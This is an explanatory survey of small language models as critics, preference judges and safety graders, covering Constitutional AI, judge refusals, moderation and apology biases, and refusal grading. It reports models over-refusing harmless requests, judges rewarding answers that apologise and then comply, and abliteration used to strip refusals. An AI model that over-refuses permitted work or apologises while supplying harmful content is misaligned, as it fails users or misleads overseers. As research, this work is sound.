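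More data then exposed the judge's bias toward shorter essays, which it had preferred in 68% of the consistent pairs. When Qian trained on all 240 pairs, the median essay shrank from 237 characters to 75, although the prompts asked for about 300. Swapping the order of the essays had removed verdicts that depended on position, but it doesn't remove a preference for short essays. Training only on pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters still cut the median to 121, probably because the conversational style that the judge liked also tends to be brief.

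To remedy this, Qian added a second term to the loss that rewards the student for reproducing the chosen essays. With a small weight on this term, the median length recovered to 156 characters and the win rate was 0.771. That student trained on all 240 pairs, but it did no better than the student trained on 89 pairs, with a win rate of 0.479 in a direct comparison.

With a small judge, the same filter would probably discard far more of the data. GLM-5.3-Flash gave consistent verdicts on 80% of pairs, while in Mikhailov and colleagues' benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B did so on only 31%. The prompts and answers differed, so the rates are not directly comparable, but a researcher should expect to label several times as many pairs as the student will use.

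## Critiques and revisions written by small models

A judge that guesses which of two answers is better still gets about half its preference labels right. Writing a useful critique is harder, because the critique must identify a real fault, describe it correctly and lead to a better answer, and a model will almost never do all three by guessing.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) states the last requirement as R(y′) > R(y), where y is the first answer, y′ is the revision and R measures how well an answer follows the constitution. Some training sets mark every revision as the better answer, so the student learns from a wrong label whenever the inequality fails.

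### The Constitutional AI procedure

Bai and colleagues use critiques in the first of two training stages.

1. A helpful chat model suggests hiding the flatmate's phone until the dishes are done.
2. The researchers draw a principle from the constitution and ask the model to criticise its answer, for instance by pointing out anything unethical. The model replies that taking someone's phone is coercive and likely to start a quarrel.
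3. They ask the model to rewrite the answer without the fault. The revision suggests a calm talk and a washing-up rota.
4. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the question followed directly by the revision. The training example leaves out the first answer and the critique, so the student learns to suggest the rota straight away.
5. The second stage is RLAIF. The student answers each question twice, and a model uses another principle to choose the less harmful answer.

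Bai and colleagues repeated the critique and revision steps to get four revisions of each answer. They also mixed ordinary helpful answers into the fine-tuning data, because a model trained only on harmful questions may become less useful on other questions.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" tested whether critiques were necessary by also asking models to revise their answers without writing a critique first. Critiques made smaller models' revisions less harmful but made little difference for large models. Even the 52-billion-parameter model often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers, probably because the revision request already tells the model to remove harmful content. These results may not carry over to today's small open models.

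A sound critique and revision can still produce a bad training example, because the student is trained only on the original prompt and the revised answer. *Contextual Constitutional AI*, a LessWrong post about experiments with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, describes a case in which both steps went well but the prompt and revised answer were still harmful when read together. It proposes choosing principles that suit the conversation instead of drawing them at random.

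### Llama 3-8B and the endless goodbye

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B. Zhang first taught the model to follow instructions, then had it answer about 11,000 questions from HH-RLHF that people had written to provoke harmful replies, and criticise and revise its answers. After fine-tuning on 10,000 of the results, the model answered such questions twice, and GPT-4o, a closed model, supplied the preference labels by choosing the less harmful answer. DPO on about 5,000 of these pairs produced the final model.

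| Measure | Instruction-tuned Llama 3-8B | After Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests in the HEx-PHI set that get a harmful answer, fell by 29 percentage points, or 40.8%. The average helpfulness score fell by 9.8%.

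Zhang suggests that the model became less helpful because it declined some toxic questions. That probably doesn't explain the drop in MT-Bench scores, since MT-Bench consists of ordinary tasks such as writing and mathematics. The model may instead have become worse at continuing a conversation, because most of the loss came in the second turn and the model had trained on single questions, each with one revised answer.

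The final model also showed what Zhang calls model collapse. At the end of some answers, it offered further help, wished the user a great day, added a smiley and then kept repeating the whole farewell. Zhang found repeated emojis in many of the revisions and concluded that the model had overfitted to them. According to Zhang, a 52-billion-parameter model avoids this problem because it can distinguish emojis from meaningful content. In the abstract, Zhang also suggests more broadly that the ability to self-improve emerges only in larger models.

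The emojis are a plausible cause, because a student that imitates repetitive text may well become repetitive. The claim about size has much less support, because Zhang trained only one size of model and Anthropic's large models had a milder version of the problem. When Bai and colleagues trained those large models for too long, the models began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts.

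The training data also differed, independently of model size. Zhang describes no helpful answers mixed in with the revisions, so the student was trained on the same kind of question and the same kind of ending throughout. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) reports a more successful attempt that did include them. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the critiques and revisions, and the team trained the base version of Mistral-7B on the revisions and a large set of ordinary chats. For DPO, they marked each revision as chosen and the first answer as rejected, without using a judge.

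Adding a modest share of the revisions to the chats raised the MT-Bench score from about 6.25 to 6.38. The scores varied more after DPO, but the team found no evidence of a significant loss of helpfulness and reported no collapse. The final model avoided harmful answers to all ten test prompts, while a model trained without the revisions did so for five. When the team added a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around safety training, the final model avoided harmful answers to five prompts and the other model to one.

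Ten prompts are too few to measure safety precisely, and Hugging Face attributes the higher MT-Bench score partly to the quality of Mistral-7B-Instruct's writing. Still, the project shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can write usable revisions, though its critiques sometimes missed plain violations of the constitution. Some revisions also began with phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response", but the team made these openings less common by putting worked examples in the prompt.

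Zhang later tested the emoji explanation in *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. Zhang used GPT-4o-mini to clean both the revisions and the pairs of answers used for DPO, and training then ran smoothly. Zhang presents this as evidence that bad data had caused the collapse. But smooth training only shows that a model is fitting its data, which can happen even when the data is repetitive. Zhang does not measure how often the new model repeats itself or include a control run on the uncleaned data.

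GPT-4o-mini also removed several faults at once, including final sentences that broke off midway. Training on unfinished answers could itself teach a student model not to stop, as could omitting the end-of-answer marker during training. A better test would remove only the emojis in one run, add helpful answers in another, and count the repetitive answers in each.

### Which model families corrected themselves

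Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, compared four models on the first three steps of constitutional AI, without fine-tuning them. Each model answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its answers and rewrote them. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and R1-Llama, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length.

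Chacón Menke and Tan used abliteration to get harmful first answers, because ordinary chat models would have refused many of these prompts. Abliteration suppresses refusals by removing one direction from a model's internal activations.

The two Llama-based models improved most, and R1-Llama's revisions contained no harmful content in several categories. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 improved little. Their critiques often failed to identify harmful answers, and some even suggested ways to make those answers more effective. Llama-3.1 usually identified the harm, but often just added a warning and left the harmful content in place. R1-Llama made both kinds of mistake.

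Abliteration affected the four models to different degrees, which makes the families hard to compare. The table shows their accuracy on a test of everyday moral judgement, where guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Before abliteration | After abliteration | Improvement from self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama | 56.8% | 56.2% | Largest |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2% | 59.4% | Large |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.7% | 71.8% | Small |
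| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.7% | 53.7% | Small |

After abliteration, Qwen2.5 lost nearly all its ability on this test and almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong. This tendency would also make it a poor critic, so we can't infer much about the ordinary Qwen2.5 from its weak result.

Damage of this kind explains Gemma-2's result less well, since Gemma-2 still scored higher on the moral test than either Llama-based model. Gemma-2 does not support system prompts, so it did not get the standing instruction to act as an ethical evaluator that the other models received. But when Chacón Menke and Tan put that instruction in the ordinary prompt, Gemma-2's answers became more harmful. Perhaps knowing what is wrong in a short test question is a different skill from noticing it unprompted in a long answer.

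The study also cannot show how much the critiques contributed. The revision prompt told each model to refuse if the question itself was harmful, so a model could write a safe revision even after a useless critique. A run without critiques, like the one Bai and colleagues did, would have separated the effect of the critiques from that of the revision prompt.

### How good the critiques are

In 2023, *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* found that most models struggled to write critiques, especially of their own answers. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well 35 models wrote critiques on nine tasks. GPT-4 scored each critique from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference critique that counted as an 8. GPT-4 had drafted the reference critiques, and people had corrected them.

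On the main test set, Mistral-7B averaged 4.70 and Llama2-7B-Chat 3.44, compared with 7.84 for GPT-4-turbo. The gap between the two small models could come from refusals, since Meta trained Llama 2 to be very cautious, or from badly formatted replies or worse critiques. Lan and colleagues do not count refusals or format errors, but the scores for each task offer some evidence. The test set has 50 critiques per task, and a separate development set has 70.

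| Task | Mistral-7B, test | Llama2-7B-Chat, test | Mistral-7B, development | Llama2-7B-Chat, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 6.40 | 4.02 | 6.16 | 2.20 |
| Question answering | 7.02 | 5.25 | 6.77 | 4.48 |
| General chat | 6.16 | 4.50 | 6.11 | 3.76 |
| Harmlessness | 6.36 | 5.74 | 6.60 | 3.53 |
| Translation | 4.12 | 3.56 | 4.07 | 5.00 |
| Mathematics and code | 3.07 | 1.98 | 2.85 | 2.06 |

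Refusals were probably not the main cause of the gap. If they were, the gap should have been widest on the harmlessness task, where the models read harmful conversations. Instead, it was widest on summaries in both the test and development sets, and summaries give a model little reason to refuse. The gap on the harmlessness task was only 0.62 points on the test set, about half the average gap, but it was 3.07 points on the development set, so refusals may have played a part.

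Format errors probably affected the critique scores less than other Llama 2 results, because GPT-4 read the critiques directly. Llama2-7B-Chat's pass rate for correcting mathematics and code is 21% in the paper's main results but exactly 0% in the detailed ones. A zero on all four tasks looks more like a program failing to parse the answers than a model failing every problem.

Weaker critiques are therefore the most likely main explanation. Across all the models, the most common failings were overlooking errors and giving poor suggestions for improvement or none at all. Thorough critiques also score higher on this scale. Human critiques written from scratch averaged only 5.61, largely because they were short and left things out, although they contained fewer mistakes than GPT-4's. Mistral-7B's 4.70 is therefore closer to human performance than to GPT-4-turbo's, at least by this measure.

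Both models date from 2023, and small models soon improved. Lan and colleagues also measured how closely models' numerical scores for answers correlated with human scores. On the development set, the correlation was 0.05 for Llama2-7B-Chat, 0.51 for Mistral-7B and 0.61 for a small Llama 3 chat model. Adding five worked examples to the prompt lowered Llama 3's correlation to 0.50, so the examples that help a small model keep to a format may also worsen its judgement.

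Better critiques did lead to better revisions. The table shows averages for the models tested, which included many large ones.

| Critique used for the revision | Open-ended tasks, score out of 10 | Mathematics and code, pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.16 | 14.4% |
| The model's own | 5.48 | 13.0% |
| Checked by people | 7.12 | 43.7% |

A model's own critique helped slightly on open-ended tasks but not on mathematics and code. Critiques checked by people helped much more, though for mathematics and code their writers could see the correct answers.

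Training a model to reason at length does not necessarily make it a good critic of its own mathematics. *Double-Checker* (2025) tested two models that DeepSeek had trained this way on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school competition. When asked to criticise its own solutions, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote no informative critiques, and the 32-billion-parameter version wrote them in 8.5% of cases. The smaller model's accuracy still rose from 57.1% to 58.7% after revision. Since none of its critiques was informative, the gain probably came from a second attempt or from chance.

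These results seem to conflict with those of R1-Llama, a very similar model that was the best of four at correcting harmful answers. The difference probably comes from the task. Harmful answers are often easy to recognise, and a polite refusal can replace most of them, whereas each wrong proof needs its own diagnosis and repair. This fits Lan and colleagues' finding that models scored higher for revising harmful answers than for any other open-ended task. Small models' critiques are therefore more promising for removing obvious harm than for correcting subtle errors.

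### The wording of a constitution

Redgate, Bean and Mahdi (2024), in *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback*, tested whether the instructions given to a critic matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large closed model, played the critic, a doctor and a patient. After each consultation, the critic gave the doctor feedback of at most 100 words, and the doctor then spoke to the patient again. The study trained no models.

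The critic worked from one of four constitutions. The first was a detailed guide to good communication with patients, and the second described how to show empathy. The third stated only that the critic was giving feedback to a doctor, and the fourth gave no guidance. The team then asked 215 people to compare the resulting conversations.

Raters preferred the detailed guide's conversations for building a relationship, involving the patient in decisions and responding to emotions. They showed no clear preference on gathering or providing information. The detailed guide did worse than both the one-line instruction and no guidance at helping patients understand how to look after their health. Raters had no clear overall favourite, and many disliked long or overly emotional replies.

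The number of raters makes the trial look larger than it was. Each constitution produced only two conversations, for a total of eight. Adding raters could show which of these conversations people liked best, but not whether a constitution would do as well in new ones. The detailed guide also had an advantage because it came from the same framework as the questions the raters answered.

Less formal evidence shows that wording can change both a small model's style and what it treats as a fault. When Hugging Face rewrote two of Anthropic's principles to ask for sarcasm and humour, Mistral-7B-Instruct's revisions became sarcastic. Chacón Menke and Tan found that their models sometimes flagged and rewrote harmless answers. They prevented this by listing the kinds of harm explicitly and telling the critic to recommend a refusal only "if necessary".

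## How safety tuning changes a judge's preferences

Safety tuning, which trains chat models to refuse harmful requests, can affect a judge's verdicts in several ways. A judge may decline to give a verdict on harmful text, or it may prefer a refusal over a helpful answer. It may also react to words common in refusals, such as an apology, even when the answer then supplies the harmful content. A judge can show one of these effects without the others, so each needs its own test.

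### Judges that decline to judge

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, ran into this problem while choosing a judge. They had written safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages and English, and wanted a language model to assess chatbots' responses. They tested three closed models, retrying each blocked judgment up to three times. The table shows the share of judgments that still failed.

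| Judge (all closed) | Safe, English | Safe, African languages | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.4% | 10.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0% | 5.2% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The team stopped the Claude run early to save money and chose GPT-5.6 Sol.

Failures like these also change what an evaluation measures. In the African languages, 61% of the prompts in the Claude run were unsafe, but only 34% of the prompts that received a verdict were. A researcher who dropped the prompts without verdicts would be testing safety mostly on safe prompts.

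These rates may not apply to small open models. A hosted service can block text with a filter separate from the model, but a model run locally has no such filter unless the researcher adds one. A local model can still refuse because of its training, but there are few measurements of how often small judges do.

The closest evidence comes from *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), which asked judges to classify text as safe or unsafe and kept only evaluations in which fewer than 2% of the replies were unusable. Tiny Aya, an open model with 3 billion parameters, met this limit. The study excluded Llama 3 8B for not meeting it, but doesn't report the model's failure rate or whether it refused to answer or ignored the required format.

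Refusal is a plausible cause, since Llama-3.1-8B almost always produced a readable verdict on harmless questions in Laddha and colleagues' study. But that model is newer and the prompt was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Refusal rates can vary widely on tasks other than judging. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B refused at most about 1% of requests to edit or draft social media posts on contested topics. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to rewrite hateful or offensive posts without the offence. An open Mistral model refused 16.9% of the posts in one dataset and 26.4% in another that named more social groups. A judge does not have to write any version of the offensive text, so it may refuse less often.

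Refusals can also cluster in one topic. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a small model, classify 200 prompts by topic and type of request. It failed on eight (4%), each time writing a refusal or a message of support instead of the classification. All eight were among the 22 prompts labelled as harmful requests about self-harm, a failure rate of 36%. The model classified all 19 self-harm prompts that only looked harmful. Researchers should count failures separately for each topic, because a low overall failure rate can include a high rate in one topic.

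### Leniency towards refusals

When a judge does give a verdict, it may rate refusals more highly than people do. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, calls this moderation bias. The evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers to their own prompt and vote for one or call a tie. Pasch took 49,938 single-prompt comparisons and had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, neither of which is small, judge the same pairs.

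A classifier sorted the answers by whether they were refusals and, if so, why. Ethical refusals cite harm, law or morality, while technical refusals cite a limitation, such as having no access to current news. Pasch trained the classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled answers, and it was 88% accurate. The table shows how often each kind of answer won.

| Kind of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
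| Ordinary answer | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 27% | 24% |

The judges seem lenient towards both kinds of refusal, but they differ from users partly because they call fewer ties. For ordinary answers, users called a tie 31% of the time, GPT-4o 9% and Llama 3 70B 3%. A judge that rarely calls ties gives every kind of answer more wins and more losses.

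Pasch also estimated how much a refusal changes an answer's chances of winning and losing, after accounting for its length, its similarity to the prompt and the same features of the competing answer. If a tie counts as half a win, the two estimates combine into a single penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{increase in loss rate} + \text{decrease in win rate})$$

| Penalty, in percentage points | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
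|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | 30 | 9 | 20 |
| Technical refusal | 18 | 19 | 27 |

Measured this way, GPT-4o penalises technical refusals almost exactly as much as users do, and Llama 3 70B penalises them more. Both judges still penalise ethical refusals less than users do, GPT-4o by 21 points and Llama 3 70B by 10. Both also penalise ethical refusals less than technical ones, whereas users penalise them more. Calling fewer ties can't explain that reversal.

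Ethical refusals made up less than 3% of the answers, so the bias would barely affect a general ranking of chatbots. The bias matters more for harmlessness data, where many pairs contain a refusal.

There appears to be no published replication with a judge of 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the two judges in the study differ too much to support a prediction for small ones. A replication would have to separate leniency towards refusals from poor judgement. Refusals usually lose with users, so a judge that guesses or always picks the first response will give them more wins than users do. Technical refusals are a check on this, because a judge that is merely unreliable should look lenient towards them as well.

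Pasch attributes the bias to training that teaches models to treat refusals as responsible behaviour. This explanation fits the difference between ethical and technical refusals, but the study did not compare judges with and without safety tuning. With open weights, a researcher could compare a small judge with an abliterated copy that no longer refuses, provided the copy's judgement is otherwise intact.

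Pasch does not take a side on whether the leniency is a fault, and there is a reasonable case for either view.

The judges may be too lenient toward refusals. Chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests, and users are then right to prefer a helpful answer. If a judge rewards those refusals, its labels can teach a student model to over-refuse. Users may also object to the tone of a refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that most models gave ethical justifications that shifted the blame onto the user. A judge may overlook this tone because it is not the one being blamed.

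Alternatively, users may undervalue refusals. Someone who asks for help with a scam has a reason to vote against a refusal, and the intended victim doesn't vote. For these requests, the judge's label may be closer than the user's vote to what an alignment researcher wants.

The win rates don't show whether the judge's leniency toward refusals is justified, because they combine refusals of harmful requests with refusals of harmless ones. A better study would first have independent people label each request as harmful or harmless. Leniency would be mostly justified for the harmful requests and clearly wrong for the harmless ones. But if the judge's preference labels are supposed to predict what users like, leniency is an error in both cases.

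### Apologies and other surface features

A judge could also favour refusals because it has learned to associate their wording with safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested this in *Safer or Luckier?* with 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child sexual abuse. They asked 11 judges which answer in each pair was safer, or whether the two were equally safe.

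In the first test, the judge compared an answer with a copy that began with an apology. In one example, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and the answer provides them. In the copy, the same tweets follow the sentence "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." Since the harmful content is identical, the judge should call a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the copy minus the share for the original, averaged over both orders of presentation.

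In the second, more realistic test, the judge compared answers from two different models. The researchers added the apology to all of one model's answers and measured how much that model's win rate changed.

| Judge | Otherwise identical answers | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +48% | +12 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66% | +6 |
| Command R | −49% | −8 |
| Command R Plus | −2% | +1 |
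| Mixtral 8x7B | +40% | +5 |
| Mistral Large | +39% | +1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67% | +10 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46% | +4 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76% | +12 |
| GPT-4o | +83% | +13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97% | +15 |

Size alone doesn't determine how an apology affects a judge's preferences. Llama 3 8B is the only judge here known to have fewer than 14 billion parameters. An apology shifted its preferences less than Llama 3 70B's in the first test but twice as much in the second. Apologies made Command R less likely to prefer a response but barely affected Command R Plus, from the same developer.

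The 12-point change is large enough to matter in practice. If Llama 3 8B rated two models as equally safe, adding a meaningless apology to one model's answers would raise that model's win rate from 50% to about 62%.

Unlike moderation bias, which rewards refusals that actually withhold help, this bias can reward harmful answers. A student model trained on the resulting labels might learn to apologise and then comply, although Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did not train any models to test this.

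Apologies may contribute to the bias in Pasch's results, but they are unlikely to be the whole cause. GPT-4o strongly favoured them in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's first test, and many refusals contain one. However, technical refusals often begin with "I'm sorry" too, and GPT-4o showed no leniency towards those. Pasch also asked which answer was better, not which was safer.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also added false citations, a closing offer of further help, or longer wording with the same meaning. None of these moved Llama 3 8B by more than 2 points in either test, but Command R disfavoured false citations by 48% when the answers were otherwise identical. Xu and colleagues, however, found that Llama-3.1-8B strongly preferred elaborate wording. They tested a newer model on answers that differed in accuracy, so both results can be right.

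When the two answers were identical, Llama 3 8B favoured the first slot by a net 64%, far more than the larger judges in Soumik's similar test. With answers from different models, the effect of position fell to 4 points.

The usual checks, agreement with human annotators and consistency across runs, would not have revealed the apology bias. The judges agreed with annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs, but those with higher agreement were not reliably more resistant to added wording. Llama 3 8B changed only 0.3% of its verdicts when the researchers ran it again, so its errors were consistent. A researcher can find the bias by adding an apology to a few hundred answers and having the judge compare them with the originals.

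Asking a judge more specific questions may help. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking whether an answer contains a particular kind of harm, instead of which answer is safer. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of responses to unsafe requests, prompts its judge to ignore disclaimers and refusal statements and check whether the user gets substantial help. A jury of judges with opposing biases also reduced the problem in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests, but the jury was still sensitive to apologies and answer position.

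### Judges and unfamiliar safety policies

Better instructions only help if the judge follows them. Alloula and colleagues tested whether judges do so by giving 13 of them different definitions of "unsafe". Four of the judges had 3 to 12 billion parameters, and two of those four were classifiers built to detect harm.

The basic policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate. It allowed neutral information on most of these subjects. One variant declared every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. A stricter variant declared any mention of the listed subjects unsafe, so even a request for self-harm support services counted. The researchers measured how often a new policy changed a judge's verdict:

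$$\text{steerability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i\mid s')\neq f(x_i\mid s)\big]$$

Here f(xᵢ | s) is the verdict on text xᵢ under the original policy s, and s′ is the new policy. The indicator **1** equals 1 if the verdict changes and 0 otherwise.

On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts under the two policy variants, but they changed about 5% on average. Removing the basic policy from the prompt changed their accuracy by no more than 2 points, so they were apparently relying on a notion of safety they already had.

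The judges could follow a new rule when it didn't conflict with that notion. When told that only mentions of ball sports were unsafe, most of them classified texts about sports and other harmless subjects with more than 95% accuracy. But under the same rule, a request for violent content is safe if it mentions no ball sport. When the researchers applied the rule to the original prompts, Tiny Aya, the 3-billion-parameter judge, and the Claude models were among those that got more than 15% wrong, which suggests that the weakness isn't limited to small judges.

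The judges adjusted to new facts more easily than to new policies. On 194 English prompts containing recent slang or events, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised their average F1 score, which combines missed harms and false alarms, by 0.06. A judge may therefore use an explanation in its prompt but still apply its old standard to the request.

Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2" more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed under the new policies on the multilingual prompts. It also improved accuracy in eight of ten comparisons across the datasets. With the first variant, for instance, balanced accuracy on those prompts rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. But when the judges assessed answers under the stricter variant, balanced accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%. Neutral labels are worth trying, but the researcher needs examples labelled under the intended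 policy to check whether the new verdicts are better.

This is a problem for RLAIF, because a constitution is also a policy that the judge must follow. If a researcher's principles allow frank discussion of self-harm but the judge's training does not, the labels may reflect the developer's policy. The problem would not be visible if the constitution agreed with the judge's training. Alloula and colleagues tested safe-or-unsafe classification, not preferences between two answers, so the size of the effect on preference labels is unknown.

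Judges also start from different standards. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026) compared six larger judges, of which the smallest open one has 27 billion parameters. It used requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance and requests for automated decisions about people. Llama-3.3-70B called 81% of these requests safe, while Gemma-3-27B called 13% safe and put most of the rest in a "dual-use" category. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged most of the answers to these requests unsafe because it considered such advice inappropriate for a language model to give. The judges agreed much more closely about answers to requests involving violence and other obvious harms. Choosing a judge therefore partly determines the safety policy, especially for requests that are sensitive but often legitimate.

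### Training on a safety-tuned judge's labels

Lyu and Rahmani directly tested how such labels affect a student. The student was Gemma-4-12B-it, a small open-weight model, and the judge was the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

One study compared two ways of labeling preferences with the same 70-billion-parameter model. In the rule-based method, the model only recorded features of each prompt and answer, such as the topic, whether the user wanted instructions, and whether the answer refused. Eight written rules then classified the answers. For example, refusing a benign request counted as unjustified, while refusing to give instructions on a sensitive topic counted as justified. A fixed ranking of these categories determined the preferred answer. As a direct judge, the model instead read the rules in plain language and classified each answer in one step.

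The direct judge reversed 93 of the 443 rule-based labels, or 21%. Lyu and Rahmani trained the student with DPO on each set of labels, using five random seeds. They then measured refusals on 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

| Training labels | Refused harmless prompts | Refused toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.19% | 86.11% |
| Direct judge | 45.58% | 84.76% |
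| Rules, prompt described anew with each answer | 44.61% | 85.07% |
| Rules, prompt described once | 40.47% | 85.01% |

The student trained on the direct judge's labels refused harmless prompts 5.11 points more often than the one trained on the main rule-based labels (last row; 95% interval 4.69 to 5.53). The gap arose because the rule-based labels made the student refuse less. The judge's labels left the refusal rate about where it had started, with a change of 0.39 points and an interval that includes zero. On toxic prompts, the two sets of labels produced no detectable difference.

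Most of the gap is also between two versions of the rule-based method, rather than between using rules and using a judge. In the earlier version, the model described the prompt again each time it read a new answer. Labels from that version produced a refusal rate 0.97 points below the direct judge's, and labels from the later version lowered it by another 4.14 points.

In the earlier version, the model described the same prompt differently depending on which answer it was reading in 291 of 481 candidate pairs. For instance, a request might look more dangerous beside a refusal than beside a helpful answer. Describing the prompt once, before the model sees any answer, prevents this. But Lyu and Rahmani changed the instructions at the same time, so they cannot attribute the whole improvement to the shared description.

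It is also uncertain whether the main rule-based labels were more accurate. The researchers compared the model's descriptions of prompts with those of six people and found that the model had wrongly reported a request for step-by-step instructions in 43 of 182 cases. The rules can turn such an error into a label that favours refusal. No one checked the model's descriptions of the answers against human judgements.

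The training pairs were also selected with the rule-based method, and the direct judge might have had a different effect on pairs chosen another way. A program counted refusals by searching the first 400 characters of each answer for typical phrases, so an answer that apologised and then complied could count as a refusal.

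## Small models as graders of refusal and harm in safety tests

The simplest way to count refusals is to search answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot help", but Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* that this caught only 56.4% of them. Safety researchers therefore often have a language model, called the grader, read and judge each answer. They use its verdicts to calculate the refusal rate or attack success rate they publish.

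### Refusal, compliance and mixed answers

The grader reads a request and the tested model's answer, then decides whether that model refused, partly complied or fully complied. Many studies allow only two verdicts, which makes mixed answers hard to classify.

Suppose a user asks for a negative review of a rival's café they have never visited. One model warns that fake reviews mislead customers and then writes the review. A second does not openly refuse, but suggests advertising the user's own café instead and offers some slogans. A third explains what makes a negative review convincing but leaves the writing to the user.

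*SORRY-Bench* counts an answer as fulfilling a request if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even with warnings around it. Every other answer is a refusal, including one that begins with "Sure" but provides nothing useful. The warning followed by a review therefore counts as fulfilment, and the slogans count as a refusal. The writing advice could count as either, depending on how much help is "substantial". *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses the same benchmark with a grading prompt that counts partial help as compliance, so the advice would probably count as compliance there.

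More labels preserve more detail, but the researcher still has to decide which count as refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses five labels: direct refusal, indirect refusal, partial compliance, compliance and no response. It counts "no response" as a refusal in its main results but not in one of its follow-up tests.

People disagree about mixed answers too. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three annotators labelled answers to the 450 prompts of XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests with alarming wording. Any two annotators agreed on 90% to 95% of the answers, but they disagreed about those that asked for clarification, mentioned a limitation before helping a little, or corrected a false premise in the question.

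Harm and refusal are separate judgments. Legal advice is one of SORRY-Bench's 44 sensitive topics, for example, but a model that gives ordinary legal advice fulfills the request without necessarily doing harm. Harm also seems harder to grade consistently. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), two judges, neither of them small, graded 21 models. The over-refusal rates they assigned had a correlation of 0.990, but their harmful-compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356.

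### SORRY-Bench's Mistral-7B grader

To build a small grader, the SORRY-Bench team collected 16 answers to each of 440 unsafe requests. Half the answers were to the original wording and half to a reworded, translated or encoded version. Six of the researchers labelled all 7,040 answers as fulfilment or refusal. They used 2,640 of the labels to fine-tune graders and the other 4,400 to test them. The table shows Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, between each grader and the human labels.

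| Grader | Plain prompt | Reasoning first | With examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.539 | 0.604 | 0.136 | 0.810 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.390 | −0.508 | 0.006 | 0.808 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.544 | 0.433 | −0.545 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.715 | 0.321 | 0.743 | 0.825 |
| GPT-4o | 0.789 | 0.749 | 0.796 | – |

Fine-tuning brought all three small models slightly above GPT-4o. The team chose Mistral-7B for its balance of speed and accuracy. It graded all 440 answers in about 11 seconds on one data-centre graphics card, while GPT-4o took over four minutes. The paper's "81%" is kappa written as a percentage, not the share of matching verdicts. If the grader judged that answers fulfilled the request as often as people did, that share was about 92%.

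The negative values come from safety tuning. According to the team, the models reacted to the unsafe request and declined to give a verdict, which counted as disagreement. These refusals were frequent enough to push agreement well below chance.

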